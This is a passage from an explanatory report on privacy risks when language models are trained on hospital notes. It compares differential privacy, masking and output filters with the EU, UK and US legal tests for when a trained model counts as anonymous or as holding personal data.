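| NER masking | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Language-model masking | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Noise alone | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Language-model masking, then noise | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Masked notes cannot really be better training material than the originals, so the 0.97 shows how much chance affects results from so few notes. The damage from the noise is too large to be due to chance. All the noisy results in the table needed an epsilon of 512 or more, which Miranda and colleagues admit provides no meaningful theoretical guarantee.

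They still recommend masking followed by noise, because only language-model masking combined with noise kept the share of leaked identifiers below 10%. Masking alone is a weak safeguard, since even GPT-4o, the language model that leaked least, missed 310 of 879 identifiers. But a hospital that wants to study side effects would learn little from the noisy notes, and could better protect the masked ones by controlling who reads them.

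### What the guarantee leaves out

Private training, like scrubbing, does not protect the prompt, so an assistant that retrieves the organ builder's chart can still repeat it.

The guarantee also covers only the data from the private stage. Marek and colleagues found that Pythia retained most of the passages it had memorized in pretraining even after private fine-tuning. Private pretraining likewise does not protect data used in later fine-tuning. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without protection, it leaked 46% of the items that appeared 50 times. In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the guarantee covers only two small parts added to a chest X-ray model, with 263,424 parameters in total, because the developers left the rest unchanged.

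Differential privacy gives little formal protection to facts that recur across many records. A hospital's notes might contain a doctor's private telephone number thousands of times. Removing any one note would hardly affect what the model learns, so the model can learn the number and still satisfy the definition. A rule list is useful here because a simple pattern can remove every copy before training.

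Finally, differential privacy permits inferences from general patterns, and such inferences may account for many of the predictions that Tonekaboni and colleagues obtained. A model that learns from 10,000 patients that a certain combination of drugs usually means the patient has HIV would have learned the same pattern without any one patient's record.

### Choosing epsilon

There is no generally accepted maximum for epsilon. The drug regulators' limit of 0.09 is a probability of identification, while epsilon limits a change in probability, so converting one to the other requires an estimate of the attacker's starting odds. Google chose 2 for VaultGemma, Noor and colleagues used 5 in their main experiment, and Marek and colleagues want less than 0.1. Critics of large values can cite the table of factors, which implies that at ε = 8 someone who starts with odds of 1 to 999 could end up 75%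 sure.

Defenders reply that this is a worst-case ceiling and that real attacks achieve much less. Noor and colleagues found almost no difference in leakage between epsilons of 3, 5 and 8. This result supports using a moderate epsilon when a smaller one would ruin the model, but a better attack could still appear after the model's release.

A hospital may also lose less performance than VaultGemma did, because it can start from a model that already learned medicine from public text. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what a model had learned in ordinary pretraining, and that the noise mainly stopped it from learning new facts. A hospital may therefore lose little if it wants the model to adopt its style of writing notes, but it may lose most of the benefit if it wants to teach the model about rare diseases.

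Che and colleagues offer a more exact way to judge a large epsilon, based on how easily an attacker could guess the secret without the record. Ignoring δ, an attacker's chance of extracting a secret is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it that way. If all nine-digit social security numbers were equally likely, a guess would be right one time in a billion, so even ε = 16 would keep the chance of extraction below 1%. But if an attacker could guess a patient's diagnosis correctly one time in ten, ε = 2 would allow a success rate of up to 74%. To keep it below 20%, the hospital would need an epsilon of less than 0.7 for all of that patient's records together.

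## The European regulators' test for an anonymous model

The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has no equivalent of Safe Harbor. Information is personal if it relates to an identified or identifiable person, and no fixed set of deletions exempts it from the law. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB, the joint board of the national authorities, whether a trained model can fall under this definition. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

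If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. If the model is not anonymous, a hospital that deploys it should check whether the company that developed it obtained the training data lawfully.

### What has to be insignificant

The Board decided that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that national authorities must judge each case. Two things must be very unlikely for every person whose data went into the training:

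- that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model
- that someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

The Board calls this level of likelihood "insignificant". The authority has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller (the organization that decides why and how to process the data) or by anyone else. Relevant factors include how unusual the training records are, who can access the model, what outside information exists, and how much time and money it would take to get that information. This is close to B in the earlier formula, with a limit on the attacker's budget.

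The test applies to every person, so a low average risk is not enough. A model fails if it protects 9,999 patients but outputs the organ builder's history.

Some models cannot pass the test. The Board's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice and a model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. Read literally, the test would also exclude nearly every general-purpose chatbot, since most of them can give a prime minister's date of birth. Their developers may not have designed them as directories of people, but the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries does not depend on what the developer intended. The test seems better suited to narrower models, such as one that reads X-rays. The Board does not draw this conclusion itself.

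### The evidence a developer can offer

The Board tells authorities to start from a 2014 opinion by its predecessor, under which data may be anonymous if nobody can single out a person in them, link records about a person or infer facts about a person. Models exist to make inferences, so the Board expects that nearly all of them will need a full assessment of the risk. It suggests looking at the following:

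| Area | What the authority examines |
|---|---|
| Sources | Whether the developer avoided or limited personal data when choosing them |
| Data preparation | Use of anonymous or coded data; removal of irrelevant personal data before training |
| Training | Methods that prevent the model from fitting individual records too closely; differential privacy |
| Outputs | Measures that make queries less likely to return training data |
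| Audits | Code reviews and theoretical analysis of the protections |
| Attack tests | Their number, frequency and quality, against attacks such as membership inference and recitation of training text |
| Documents | Risk assessments, assumptions about attackers, the ratio of training data to model parameters, and who ran which tests |

The Board states that the presence or absence of any item is not conclusive and that developers may use other methods that protect people equally well, so its test is not a rule list. It also treats success in an attack test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Google's zero counts for memorized personal data would therefore support a claim that its model is anonymous but would not prove it.

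### Where an output filter counts

An output filter can make a query less likely to return personal data. The Board accepts this as evidence but notes that such measures may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model, a case the assessment should also consider.

Suppose a hospital's model outputs the organ builder's history with probability 0.001 each time someone enters the right opening words, and an exact-match filter blocks 99% of those outputs. A user who tries 1,000 times has a 1% chance of seeing the history, compared with 63% without the filter. The chance is still 63% for someone who copies the parameters, because they can run the model without the filter.

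A filter alone is therefore almost no evidence that an open-weight model is anonymous. It is stronger evidence when the parameters stay on a hospital's own servers. The Board allows authorities to expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. The hospital still has to consider unintended disclosure of the model, for example through theft.

A proposed amendment to the GDPR would give filters a more definite role. The European Commission put it forward in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026) reproduces the amendment, which covers especially sensitive categories of data, such as health data. A developer who finds such data in a training set or a model would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's outputs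 and away from third parties.

That would make filtering a legal fallback, but the model would not be anonymous because it would still contain the data. The duty covers only what the developer "identifies", so a hospital whose detector missed the organ builder's history would not have to block it.

### Compared with HIPAA's risk test

Expert Determination, HIPAA's risk judgment, differs from the Board's test in what it judges, which attackers it considers and who has to prove what:

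| | Expert Determination | Opinion 28/2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The information a hospital releases | The trained model, including its parameters and its answers |
| Attacker | An anticipated recipient with reasonably available information | The controller or anyone else reasonably likely to gain access, including unintended third parties |
| Proof | An expert finds that the risk is very small and documents why | The controller has to satisfy the authority that its measures work |

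The first row matters most for memorization, because HIPAA does not limit what a model reproduces from de-identified notes. In Europe the same notes might still be personal data, because deleting the 18 categories of identifiers does not establish anonymity under the GDPR. If they are, the authority would also examine the model.

The rules on proof are also stricter in Europe. A US expert who has documented a reasonable method has complied with the rule. In Europe, the EDPB says that if an authority cannot confirm that a developer's measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability under the GDPR. A developer with a safe model but poor records could therefore be found in breach.

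### Do the weights hold personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view five months earlier. In a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, it argued that storing a language model does not involve processing personal data, because the model contains none. Training turns tokens into numbers that describe how they relate to one another, and no single token or number points to a person. When a name appears in an answer, the system has just generated it, so the law applies to the prompt and the answer but not to the stored model. On this view, people could demand the correction of an output but not the erasure of their data from the model.

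Developers make a similar argument. OpenAI tells users that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and that training only adjusts the numbers that make up the model.

The description of tokens is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A compressed file can contain a medical record even though no single byte of it points to a person. The Board argues along similar lines that information can relate to a person even if its technical form hides the connection, provided that someone can extract it by reasonable means. Extraction experiments show that this is sometimes possible. The Pythia model that reproduced a passage from an Enron email in 16.2% of attempts must have held the information needed to reproduce it, whatever we call that form of storage.

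The Hamburg authority anticipated this reply. It considered that extraction attacks may need disproportionate effort, and that output matching the training data does not by itself prove storage. There is some support for both points. Luo and colleagues found that many apparently memorized email addresses were guessable from the prompt, and Hayes and colleagues sometimes assumed hundreds of thousands of attempts. But these are reasons to examine each model rather than exempt them all. Similarly, extracting one person's email from a model doesn't prove that it retained anything recoverable about most of the other people in its training data.

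Two courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law, though neither ruling binds data protection authorities. In November 2025, a London court held in a case brought by Getty Images that an image generator's weights did not store copies of the photographs used in training. A week later, a Munich court held that an OpenAI model did contain song lyrics that it could reproduce.

### Whose means of identification count

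In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case about whether the same data can be personal for one organization and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told these people that Deloitte might receive their data. A lower court annulled that finding, but the Court of Justice reversed the lower court's decision, according to CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025).

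The Court held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), it also held that coded data are personal for a recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify the people. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the duty to inform those people depends instead on the controller's viewpoint when it collects the data, and the SRB knew who had written each comment.

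If the same reasoning applies to models, the same parameters could be personal data for the hospital that trained the model and anonymous for a company that downloads it. The hospital still has the notes and can check which patient an answer describes. The company would see a story about an organ builder and might have no realistic way to learn his name.

This helps a developer who supplies a model to one known customer much more than it helps a developer who publishes one, because anyone can download a public model. The ruling came nine months after the Board's Opinion and did not concern a model, so how the two fit together is still unsettled.

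### The definition in December 2026

The GDPR's definition of personal data has not changed. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed adding that information is not necessarily personal for one organization merely because another can identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026. They thought a definition should state what personal data is, "instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

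The member states removed the change to the definition but kept part of the idea in proposed rules on pseudonymization, the replacement of identifying details with codes. A September 3 draft described in Tar (2026), *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, treats coded data as not personal for an organization that cannot identify the individual. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also addressed what happens when that organization passes the data to someone who can identify the individual.

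The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21. The position keeps the current definition and clarifies when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. On November 19, a coalition of civil society groups, unions, academics and companies urged legislators not to weaken the law, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

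The Board's Opinion covers only models trained on personal data. Under a rule like the one in the September draft, a company that trained a model on coded hospital notes and could not identify the patients might argue that the Opinion does not apply, even if the model later output a medical history that a patient's relatives would recognize.

### The UK's version

The UK has its own version of the GDPR. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on anonymisation in March 2025 that requires the chance of identification to be "sufficiently remote". Like the EU Court, the ICO considers who holds the information, since the same data can identify people when one organization holds it but not when another does. It recommends the motivated-intruder test, which is based on an intruder without specialist skills. This may underestimate the risk for a public model,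 because researchers have described extraction attacks in enough detail for anyone to copy.

The guidance deals mainly with datasets. The ICO addressed language models more directly in December 2024, in its response to a consultation on generative AI. It rejected the idea that models have no data protection implications of their own. It also warned developers who focus on PII that the legal term "personal data" covers more than PII.

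### How small is "insignificant"?

The Board sets no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" risk. It takes the word from earlier rulings of the EU Court, including *Breyer* (2016), a case about the internet addresses of website visitors. There the Court considered the risk insignificant if identifying someone was illegal or took so much time, money and labor that it was practically impossible. Language models with web search have reduced the effort needed to identify someone, so a model that was anonymous when its developer released it might not remain so.

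The Board also doesn't specify how many queries to assume. In the filtered hospital model example, the chance of seeing the organ builder's history is 0.001% for one attempt and 1% for 1,000. With the earlier 75% chance that a reader then picks the right man, the risk after 1,000 attempts is about 0.75%, far below the 9% that the European Medicines Agency accepts for published trial reports. But if a model had memorized the histories of a million patients equally well, and someone made 1,000 attempts for each, the same rate would expose about 7,500 people. The Board doesn't say whether a risk that is small for each person can become significant when many people share it. It recommends differential privacy but doesn't suggest a value for epsilon.

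Decisions about actual models could gradually supply these numbers. In May 2025, the Irish authority, which had asked for the Opinion, reviewed Meta's plan to train models on public posts by adults in the EU and did not block it. The authority noted that Meta had agreed to de-identify data and to filter both training sets and outputs, and it asked the company to report later on how well these measures worked. In its public statement, it treated the output filter as one of several safeguards and did not rule on whether the resulting model was anonymous.
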